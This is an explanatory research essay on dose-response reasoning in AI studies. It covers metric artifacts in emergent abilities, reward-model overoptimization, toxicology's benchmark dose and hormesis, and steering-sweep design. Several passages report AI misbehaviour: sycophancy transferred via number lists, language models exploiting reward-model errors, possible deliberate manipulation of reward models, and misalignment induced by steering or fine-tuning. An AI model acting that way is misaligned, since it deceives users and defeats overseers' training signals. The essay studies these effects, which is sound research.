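Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether sudden jumps in ability with model size depend on how answers are scored. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with size when the answers were four or five digits long, but when the same outputs were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92%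 of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of metric can create a sudden jump in performance as models grow. In one example, an image classifier counted as successful only if it labelled several images in a row correctly. The paper claims that some published jumps are illusions, but not that all jumps are.

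The same worry applies to emergent misalignment, where many studies count answers below a cut-off score. The cut-off does not explain the pattern in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, because using average scores instead led to the same conclusion for every model and seed. However, the label "consistent" is also a cut-off, since it requires two significant results.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

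Du and colleagues used their clean series to test whether the metric explains the threshold. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and two sets of mathematics problems, their models stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer.

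The other eight tests improved from the start, so the threshold is not a general property of the models. Something relevant may also have changed before the loss fell to 2.2, because the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, was already improving. Du and colleagues point out, however, that this score can improve without the model getting better at picking the right answer.

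Later work has mostly settled on a middle position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols where performance jumps even under the smoother metrics. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length, which a single badly chosen metric could not produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains some jumps but not all, and considers it an open question which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

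Averaging over questions can also create or hide a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a test that mixes easy and hard questions can appear to have a threshold even though each group of questions gives a smoother curve.

A smooth metric also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to changes in the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40, but also raises that of one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. The larger model now picks the wrong option, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before.

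The metric that jumps may be the one that matters for safety, because an attacker needs a whole program that works, and a program with one fatal error may be as useless as one with ten. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this reply to the metric explanation and adds that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the ability appear. The explanation is still useful to forecasters, because per-token accuracy can show progress while whole answers still fail, but they have to choose that measure before the jump.

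### When the seed decides

Some jumps in performance as models get larger come from testing only one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, with some models handling the longer numbers well and others failing. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

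In the series that varied depth, the ability first became learnable at three layers, but most seeds succeeded only in larger models. A researcher with one model per size would therefore probably see the jump and place the threshold too high. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error, so the metric did not create them.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They replaced the top layers of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model with random values and continued training it on news mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds per mix. With 5% MMLU data, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20% all scored around or above chance. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10%. Resetting the top layers is a substitute for pretraining 80 models that takes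 less compute, but full pretraining runs might vary less.

With only two seeds per model, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cannot rule out the same explanation for its threshold. If the chance of a significant result rose smoothly with size from 30% to 60% to 90%, the chance that both seeds would give one would rise from 9% to 36% to 81%. Many mid-sized models would be misaligned with one seed and not the other, as three of the 12 models were.

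### Trends that reverse

A trend across small models can also reverse in larger ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers in 2023 documented tasks with inverse scaling, on which larger models did worse, and others with U-shaped scaling, on which performance fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger models.

A tempting wrong answer could make success rates fall and then rise with model size. Suppose each prompt asks for a well-known proverb with a different last word. A small model has memorized only 10% of the proverbs and follows the instruction on the rest, so it succeeds 90% of the time. A medium model has memorized 90% of them and follows the instruction on only a fifth of those, so its success rate falls to 28%. A large model has memorized them all but follows the instruction 95% of the time. Anyone who had tested only the first two models would have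 predicted that the third would fail.

Zhao and colleagues found a dip with a different cause. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer random seeds produced successful models, although the successful models did not get worse. Reporting the success rate separately from the performance of successful models would show which had changed.

The effect of model size on emergent misalignment may also reverse. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues in which misalignment fell somewhat as models grew from 1 to 32 billion parameters. That trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and extrapolating it to DeepSeek-V3.1 would have given the wrong prediction.

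### Optimisation as a dose

More training can make a model worse even when its training score keeps rising. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then optimise a language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and with too much optimisation the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

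Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting dose-response curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the "gold", or true, reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

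The simpler of their two methods is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The dose d is the distance from that model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of distance and is unrelated to the steering coefficient. The constant β sets how quickly the gain shrinks as optimisation continues. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance.

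For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The applied dose n grows far faster than the distance d. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 less than doubles the distance, and an experimenter who stopped at 100 would see the reward still rising. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at up to n = 60,000. A successful prediction that far outside the original range is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

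For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to earn more reward, the formula that fit best was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with different constants. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further for a given improvement, so the same d does not represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods. Penalising distance from the starting model acted much like stopping early and did not raise the reward available at any given distance.

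Gao and colleagues also produced a clean size series by varying one thing at a time. When they fixed the language model and the amount of data, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies were harder to exploit. When they fixed the proxy instead, language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance and the larger one gained less, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

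The gold reward came from a model, so the curves leave out the errors people make when judging answers. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

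## What can the shape of a curve establish, and what can it not?

The shape of a dose-response curve can make some explanations of an effect much less likely, but it rarely leaves only one. A steady rise can come from an ingredient the experimenter did not mean to test. An apparent threshold may only be the result of a small sample, and two curves that each only rise or only fall can combine into one with a peak.

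### The argument from a steady rise

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), Austin Bradford Hill asked when doctors may conclude that something associated with a disease also causes it. One of his examples was lung cancer among British doctors. The annual death rate per 1,000 was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked 25 or more.

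The gradient makes it harder to believe that some other habit gives smokers cancer, because that habit would have to be more common among smokers and more common still among heavy smokers. Bradford Hill thought such a habit should be easy to detect, and he was prepared to dismiss critics who could not name one.

He listed the gradient as one of nine considerations, and he regarded none of them as indisputable evidence or as essential. If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, he wrote, the case against cigarettes would have been weaker but not necessarily lost, since a more complicated relationship might still be causal.

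The argument fails when a rival cause also rises with the dose. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020) gives the example of tuberculosis, which might be more common among heavier drinkers only because they live in more crowded homes. Suppose 10% of non-drinkers, 30% of moderate drinkers and 50% of heavy drinkers live in crowded homes, and that tuberculosis affects 5 people per 1,000 in crowded homes and 1 per 1,000 elsewhere. The rates in the three groups would be 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0 per 1,000, rising evenly even though alcohol has no effect. This gradient would disappear if we compared only people in crowded homes.

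A real cause can also lack a gradient. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (2005) mentions inhaled steroids for asthma, which presumably improve lung function but have shown no dose-response relationship, possibly because all the tested doses were on the plateau.

### What the rise adds in a controlled experiment

An experimenter who sets the dose avoids Bradford Hill's problem, which is that people's way of life can affect the dose they receive. In a steering experiment, the experimenter chooses the steering strength α. If the model behaves differently at α = 2 than at α = 0, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the intervention as a whole caused the difference.

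A steady rise with dose is some evidence that the result is not due to chance. If the intervention had no effect, four measurements would still come out in rising order one time in 24, but six would do so only one time in 720.

It is harder to tell which ingredient of the intervention caused the effect. A larger α adds more of the chosen direction but also disturbs the model more. A larger share of insecure code means less good data and possibly shorter answers. Because these ingredients change together, a rising curve is equally consistent with any of them being the cause.

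Suppose a steering vector raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 10%, 18% and 26% at α = 1, 2 and 3, while random vectors of the same length raise it to 7%, 12% and 17%. If the effect of the direction simply adds to the effect of disturbing the model, the disturbance accounts for 15 of the 24 points gained at α = 3. The evidence for the direction is therefore the gap between the two curves rather than the full rise under steering, and that gap widens by 3 points per unit of α.

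Negative doses also help test whether damage alone explains a response. Pushing a model by −0.10 disturbs it as much as pushing it by +0.10, so damage alone should move the response the same way in both cases. It therefore cannot easily explain why the moral scores in Yu and colleagues' experiment moved in opposite directions. However, reversing a small push along almost any direction roughly reverses its effect, so researchers still need to compare the chosen direction with random vectors to show that its effect is unusually large.

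An experimenter could also keep the length of the added vector fixed and vary its angle to the chosen direction. A vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0, 0.5 or 1 to that direction has a component of 0, 5 or 10 along it. If the response still rises as this component grows, the vector's length cannot be the reason.

### Zero out of a hundred

An experimenter who reports a threshold has usually seen only that nothing turned up in a finite sample at some low dose. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is

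(1 − p)^n

If each answer independently shows a behavior with probability p, the chance that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean answers. That rate is 2.95% for n = 100 and close to 3/n for larger samples, so it is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean answers and 0.03% after 10,000.

The next dose up may not settle the matter either. If one dose gives 0 harmful answers in 100 and the next gives 5, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the doses were equally harmful.

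Collecting more answers can help distinguish a detection limit from a true threshold. If the apparent threshold drops each time the sample grows, it is a detection limit, since a true threshold would stay where it is. But no sample can exclude a very small effect below the threshold, so the case for a true one must rest partly on the mechanism, such as two components with enough spare capacity to back each other up.

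Knowledge of the mechanism can also be evidence against a threshold. *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships* (Mushak, 2007) describes experiments in which the hormone estradiol turned male turtle embryos female. The lowest dose tested, 40 trillionths of a gram per gram, reversed the sex of 14% of them. The researchers argued that the embryos' own estrogen had already taken the system past any threshold, so any addition would have some effect. A similar argument may apply to a model that gives a few harmful answers before anyone intervenes.

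### A "sharp phase transition" at 250 examples

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) claim in *Subliminal Corruption* that subliminal learning has a threshold. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements, and another to correct them. The sycophantic copy then wrote lists of 20 random numbers. Vir and Bhatnagar fine-tuned copies of the corrective model on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of these lists.

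At 250 lists, sycophancy reached about 94%, which the paper reports as a change of more than 50%. With more lists, it stayed within roughly 10 points of that level. The paper concludes that alignment fails "in a sharp phase transition" instead of degrading gradually.

The experiment cannot show how sharp the change was because it included no counts between 100 and 250. Sycophancy might have jumped at a single count or risen steadily across the interval. A Hill curve with n = 4.8, for example, has no true threshold but can rise from 10% to 90% of its maximum effect over that range.

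They define the "breaking point" as the smallest tested number of lists at which the model's sycophancy exceeds that of the original GPT-2 by 5%. Any curve that rises far enough has such a point, so finding one does not distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise. If sycophancy started at the original model's level and rose in a straight line by one percentage point per 40 lists, it would be 2.5 points higher at 100 lists and 6.25 points higher at 250, so the breaking point would still be 250.

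The scoring could also have made the change look sharper. The judge was a small model that measures how similar two pieces of text are in meaning. Suppose it labelled an answer sycophantic when the answer was more similar to a sycophantic reference answer than to a corrective one, and that the difference between the two similarities (sycophantic minus corrective) had a standard deviation of 0.05 across answers. Moving the average difference from −0.05 to +0.08 would then raise the share labelled sycophantic from 16% to 95%. Scoring can make abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models in the same way. Similarity is also a questionable measure of sycophancy, because "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" have nearly the same words and topic.

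Other results in the paper look gradual. Scores on public benchmarks fell steadily in most of the models, including control models trained on number lists from the original GPT-2. Reasoning scores dropped by about 25% in all of them. Training a small model on number lists evidently damages it no matter which model wrote them, so the control models are the right comparison for sycophancy too. The paper instead measures the breaking point against the original GPT-2.

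A change of 50 points is much larger than the later fluctuations, so sycophancy on this measure probably rose between 100 and 250 lists. But the paper mentions no repeated runs, and the rise might occur at a different number of lists with another random seed. Several runs at 125, 150, 175 and 200 lists, with the average similarity reported next to the percentage, would show whether the transition is sharp.

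### Switches that average to a slope

A smooth curve does not establish that the underlying changes are gradual. Each of 100 prompts could switch abruptly from harmless to harmful answers at its own dose, and the average could still rise smoothly. For example, if 20 prompts have switched by dose 1, 33 by dose 2, 50 by dose 4, 67 by dose 8 and 80 by dose 16, the average follows a gentle Hill curve with n = 1 and a half-maximal dose of 4.

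Sampling each prompt repeatedly at a single dose can distinguish the two cases. At dose 4, the average rate of harmful answers is 50% in both. Half of the switching prompts give a harmful answer every time and the other half never do, whereas prompts that each follow the smooth curve all give one about half the time.

Averaging gradual responses cannot produce an abrupt curve. The slope of an average is the average of the individual slopes, so at any dose at least one prompt must respond at least as steeply as the average does. If the average changes abruptly, some prompts must also change abruptly, and at nearly the same dose.

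### Why toxicologists prefer the benchmark dose

Toxicologists have long had to choose a starting point for safety limits without knowing whether a threshold exists. Their traditional choice is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose tested at which a study found no evidence of harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), the current guidance of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), criticises this measure because it depends on which doses the researchers chose and on the study's statistical power.

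Small studies tend to produce higher no-effect levels, which makes a substance look safer. The same thing would happen with a language model. Suppose a model never gives harmful answers at dose zero, but does so 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the time at doses 1, 3, 10 and 30. If every sample contains exactly the expected number of harmful answers, an ordinary significance test against dose zero gives these results:

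| Answers per dose | Harmful answers at doses 1, 3, 10 and 30 | Lowest dose with a significant effect | No-effect level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 | None | 30 |
| 50 | 0.5, 1.5, 5, 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 500 | 5, 15, 50, 150 | 3 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row, but the smallest study leads to the conclusion that a dose is safe even though almost a third of answers at that dose are harmful.

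The benchmark dose avoids this. Researchers choose a small effect in advance, fit a curve to all the data and find the dose at which the curve reaches that effect. In an example from EFSA's earlier guidance, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), the background response is 8.7 and the chosen effect is a 5% increase, to 9.14. The fitted curve reaches that level at a dose of 21.5. The uncertainty in the fit puts the lower bound at 18, and regulators normally use this lower number. A small or noisy study gives a wider interval and therefore a smaller lower bound, so poor data lead to more caution.

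The two earlier Hill curves both begin at 10% harmful answers and are half-maximal at dose 4, but the benchmark dose for 5 extra percentage points is 0.27 on the gentle curve (n = 1) and 2.0 on the steep one (n = 4). These doses describe the low end of each curve without requiring us to decide whether the steep one has a threshold. *Quantitative evaluation of genotoxicity data for risk assessment and regulatory decision-making* (2026) reports wide agreement that the benchmark dose is better than no-effect levels and "breakpoint" doses for chemicals that damage DNA.

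Claims about fine-tuning data have the same weakness as a no-effect level. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the data was bad health advice, but that figure depended on the shares they tested and the answers they sampled. A benchmark dose, here the estimated share of bad data that produces, say, 1% misaligned answers, would be easier to compare with other studies if reported with its uncertainty interval.

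The benchmark dose depends on the formula fitted to the data, so EFSA recommends averaging over a set of 16 formulas. The approach also assumes that the response is monotonic. Despite criticism, the no-effect level remains the usual reference point for pesticides, according to the EFSA opinion *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* (2026), and EU rules still require it.

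### A peak from two curves that never turn back

When a steered behaviour rises and then falls, it is tempting to conclude that strong steering reverses the effect of weak steering. A peak needs no reversal. Suppose an answer counts as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and also makes sense. Let the tendency towards the behaviour be

α² / (1 + α²)

which only rises, and let the chance that the answer is coherent be

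1 / (1 + (α/3)⁴)

which only falls. If the two are independent, the success rate is their product:

| α | Tendency | Coherence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The success rate peaks at about 0.68, near α = 1.8. The tendency is strongest at α = 5, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model resists the behaviour there.

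Scoring behaviour and coherence separately would reveal this. Dividing the success rate by the coherence rate at α = 3 gives 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, which recovers the tendency. With real answers, this division measures how often the behaviour appears among coherent answers. It can underestimate the tendency if answers stay coherent only on prompts where steering has a weak effect.

This explanation fits Bas and Novak's sweep fairly well, including the formatting habits that kept rising as coherence collapsed.

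### Other ways to get a peak

Several other causes produce the same shape, and each calls for a different measurement:

| Cause | What happens | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed mechanisms | One raises the response at low doses and another lowers it at higher doses | Block one mechanism and repeat the sweep |
| Mixed population | Some prompts switch on at low doses and others switch off at high doses | A separate curve for each prompt |
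| Competing words | A word loses probability to stronger words for the same concept | The total probability of all the concept's words |
| Noise | One dose scores high by chance | New samples and new seeds at the peak and on both sides of it |

Suppose one mechanism adds up to 30 percentage points and is half-maximal at dose 1, while an opposing mechanism subtracts up to 30 and is half-maximal at dose 10. With n = 1 for both, the net effect is 12 points at dose 1, 16 at dose 3, 12 at dose 10, and 2 at dose 100. Cells contain circuits like this. *Non-monotonic dynamics and crosstalk in signaling pathways and their implications for pharmacology* (2015) discusses "feed-forward" loops, in which a signal acts on its target by more than one route, and finds that they can produce peaks even when the routes do not oppose each other. It adds that automated drug screens probably miss many such peaks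 because they test too few concentrations.

The curve for a mixed population can peak even when no member's curve does. For example, 60 of 100 prompts might get harmless answers at first and harmful ones from dose 1, while the other 40 get harmful answers at first and harmless ones from dose 3. The share of harmful answers would then be 40% at dose 0, 100% at dose 2 and 60% at dose 4. Plotting each prompt separately would reveal this. A single prompt's curve can also peak, as it did for one question in the insecure-code experiments, and that peak needs another explanation.

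### Peaks that depend on one dose

Noise can easily create a false peak in a curve. If three doses lie on a plateau, random error will give one of the two lower doses the highest measured effect in two cases out of three, and the curve will seem to decline after that dose.

Toxicologists have measured how often reported peaks hold up. More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, another EFSA document, describe a review of 179 animal data sets with at least five dose groups and signs of a non-monotonic response. The reviewers asked six questions about each:

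- Could random scatter around a flat line explain the data?
- Could random scatter around a monotonic curve explain them?
- Does the apparent peak depend on a single outlying dose group?
- Is the rise or the fall smaller than 5%?
- Is the curve too steep to be biologically realistic?
- Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

Only 10 of the 179 data sets passed on every question, and 36 passed on five questions. In most cases, a single outlying dose group probably caused the apparent peak or dip.

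The question about outliers is easy to apply to steering. In Yap's autonomy curve, two doses support the peak and two support the collapse, so neither depends on a single dose, but the dip in the tool-use curve does.

Statistics alone may not determine a curve's shape. A second team redrew each animal data set 10,000 times, allowing for its random error, and counted how often each shape appeared. For sperm counts in rats exposed to bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, one method gave a U-shaped curve 48% of the time and a rising curve another 48%, while a different method gave a rising curve every time. The EFSA opinion concludes that there is no gold standard for detecting non-monotonic responses and that researchers should also ask whether a known mechanism could produce them.

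### The dispute over hormesis

The longest argument about such curves concerns hormesis, in which a low dose stimulates a response that a high dose inhibits. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese and his colleagues searched 20,285 articles and found 668 dose-response curves that met their entry requirements. By their criteria, 245 of these (37%) showed hormesis.

Mushak objected that only 74 of the 668 curves (11%) had passed a conventional significance test. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis*, replied that only 213 of the curves had been reported with such a test, so the right figure is 74 out of 213, or 35%. Mushak (2010), in a letter also titled *Hormesis*, answered that the denominator depends on the question. Both calculations are correct. The 11% is the share of all the curves that had been shown to be hormetic by the usual standard. Calabrese's 35% makes more sense as an estimate of how common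 hormesis is, because the 11% is calculated as if every untested curve had failed.

Chance explains some of the 35%, but probably not most of it. When three low doses are each compared with the control group, the chance of at least one false positive in the stimulating direction is about 7%, close to the 5.2% that Calabrese's team estimated. Calabrese also reports that among roughly 1,800 responses at doses below the no-effect level, those above the control outnumbered the rest by 2.5 to 1.

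The selection of curves is a more serious concern. Each had to include at least two doses below the no-effect level, and Mushak points out that requiring three or four would have reduced the count. The requirement could also favour hormesis because of chance variation in the control groups. If a control group happens to score low, every low dose looks stimulating, but if it happens to score high, the low doses look harmful, which lowers the no-effect level and may disqualify the curve.

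The practical dispute is whether regulators should assume hormesis unless there is evidence against it. Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, argue that hormesis appears to be more common than the curves regulators now use, such as a straight line with no threshold. Mushak replies that there is little good evidence of hormesis in people. Lead damages children's developing brains at very low levels in the blood, and a pooled analysis found the relationship stronger below 10 micrograms per decilitre than above. Several expert bodies have kept the straight-line assumption for cancer caused by radiation, though two French academies questioned it at low doses in a joint report.

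A real benefit at a low dose may apply to only one outcome or one group. Advocates cite moderate drinking as an example of hormesis in adults, but Mushak notes that moderate drinking during pregnancy can injure the fetal brain. A 35% frequency of hormesis across laboratory studies would therefore not justify assuming that a low dose of a particular chemical is good for people.

### Low doses of hormone-like chemicals

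It is disputed whether low doses of endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, do harm. Safety tests usually give animals high doses and use the results to predict what happens at the much lower doses people encounter. That prediction can fail badly if the dose-response curve is not monotonic. Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*, argue that these chemicals can have effects at low doses that can't be predicted from high doses. They consider non-monotonic curves common in cells, animals and human populations.

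Rhomberg and Goodman (2012), in *Low-dose effects and nonmonotonic dose–responses of endocrine disrupting chemicals*, object that the review collects favourable examples without weighing all the relevant data, and that it treats any statistically significant association as evidence that a chemical causes harm. This criticism weakens the claim that nonmonotonic curves are common more than the claim that they exist, because a few solid examples are enough to show that they exist.

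EFSA's 2021 opinion examined two of the most disputed chemicals, BPA and DEHP. For BPA, More, Benford and colleagues found no clear sign of a non-monotonic response. Many of the studies had used only two or three doses besides the control, too few to identify a peak confidently. For DEHP, which makes plastics flexible, they found a plausible non-monotonic effect on testosterone levels after birth, supported by several possible mechanisms. A change in a hormone level is an intermediate effect, so this finding does not establish harm.

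EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) suggested that the controversy over BPA may have lasted longer because too few studies were designed to detect low-dose effects. *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health* (2026) still describes the question as open and recommends judging each chemical and each outcome separately.

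## When does a single setting mislead, and how should a sweep be designed?

Testing one setting can show that an intervention has an effect. It misleads when the conclusion is about untested settings, such as a claim that the intervention never works, beats a rival method, or matters at ordinary strengths.

### A dose too weak to show the effect

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned by steering alone. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small group of directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. As Nadaf added these directions to the model's activations at increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%,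 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%.

An experimenter who tested only the strength that gave 0.3% misaligned answers, and sampled 100 answers, would have had a 74% chance of seeing no misaligned ones. The subspace would then have looked irrelevant.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a check for this error in studies of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Researchers increase the permitted alteration until the classifier gets everything wrong. If an attack still fails with no limit on the alteration, the attack is faulty. Similarly, a null result for a steering vector is much more informative if the same vector, run through the same code, has a clear effect at a higher dose.

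### Breakdown mistaken for the behaviour

The autonomy vector had a perfect score at α = 5 because the model had stopped using its tools. A model's breakdown at high doses can also distort a fitted curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compared the same model's half-maximal doses in ordinary chat and as an agent. In one OLMo model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, after its text had become incoherent. The curve fit the fall instead of the rise, which put the agent's half-maximal dose at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat.

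The agent therefore seemed to need more than twice the dose. Directly reading off where each response crossed the halfway mark gave the opposite result, with the agent needing about 3.6 units less. The paper excludes this case from its conclusions, although it had the largest positive shift in the data.

Incoherence can also hide a behaviour. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. One step above the strength that gave a measured misalignment rate of 45.4%, the rate fell, but 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

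### Rankings that reverse

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared one defence with PGD-AT, a standard method that trains a classifier on attacked images. The defence did better than PGD-AT when the attack could make alterations of size 0.05, but worse at size 0.15. A paper that tested only one of these sizes would have missed the reversal.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three recent conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one size of alteration. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes a fixed size limit as standard, and argues that evaluations should use the whole curve of accuracy against alteration size.

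A single dose can also mislead in steering research. An earlier study had classed models as amplifiers if steering had a larger effect in an agent than in chat, and as attenuators if the effect was smaller. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* recalculated the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect over a range of doses. In one Qwen model it ran from 10.05 down to 0.84. In all five cases that the paper could score, the model was an amplifier at one dose and an attenuator at another.

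The two curves explain the Qwen result. The half-maximal dose was 20.6 in the agent and 33.0 in chat, so moderate doses took effect in the agent but did little in chat. At high doses both responses were near their maximum, so the ratio settled near 1.

Steering methods can also respond differently to increased strength. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), increasing the strength of ODESteer sharply lowered its win rate on a test of answer quality in two models. Contrastive activation addition often did better on the same test at higher strengths.

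### Choosing the best setting and reporting its score

Suppose 14 steering strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and an experimenter tests each on 100 different prompts. The best of the 14 will score about 58.5% on average, so someone who reports that score will overstate the true success rate by about 8.5 points because of chance.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for controlling two Gemma models, including steering, prompting and fine-tuning. For most of the adjustable methods, they tried 14 strengths and chose the one with the highest overall score on the evaluation data. They acknowledge this may make the chosen settings look too good. The bias is probably small, because each score averages about 5,000 answers.

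### Projecting an extreme dose onto ordinary conditions

At dose 16, the steep Hill curve from earlier (n = 4) is 79.7 percentage points above its baseline. If the effect were proportional to the dose, the rise at dose 1 would be 5.0 points, but it is actually 0.3. On the gentle curve (n = 1), the same calculation predicts a rise of 4 points, but the actual rise is 16. Extrapolating from a single dose can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Yang and colleagues found that strong steering generally harmed a model's other abilities, while some weak steering improved them.

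Nadaf's experiment shows a subtler version of this problem. At the highest usable strength, the persona subspace misaligned the ordinary model more often than bad fine-tuning data had misaligned a comparison model. But removing the subspace from the comparison model's activations while it wrote its answers removed only 36% of its misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), so the first result doesn't establish that the subspace accounts for all of that misalignment. The rest may arise in other ways, or this kind of removal may be too weak, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

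### When one setting is enough

A single well-controlled result proves that an effect can occur. If a vector makes a model misaligned at one strength, and random vectors of the same length do not, researchers don't need to test other strengths to show that this direction can misalign the model. One setting is also enough when the question concerns only that setting, such as whether a product works at the strength its developer will use.

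The other good reason to use a single setting is to screen many candidates. Wang and colleagues had looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) followed up by taking the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and steering misaligned models towards each one at the same strength, 0.4 times the median length of the activations.

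Several features made the models aligned again when activated. The best, which the post calls the "assistant persona" feature, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. This is strong evidence that activating the feature can suppress misalignment. The models' answers stayed coherent, so breakdown can't explain the drop in misalignment. The other features act as a partial placebo, because each gave a push of the same size and most worked less well.

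The positive results don't show how much of the feature a model needs, or whether the feature has the same effect at its natural level. The order of the top ten is less certain than the winner's success, because all the others increased incoherence and the order might have been different at another strength.

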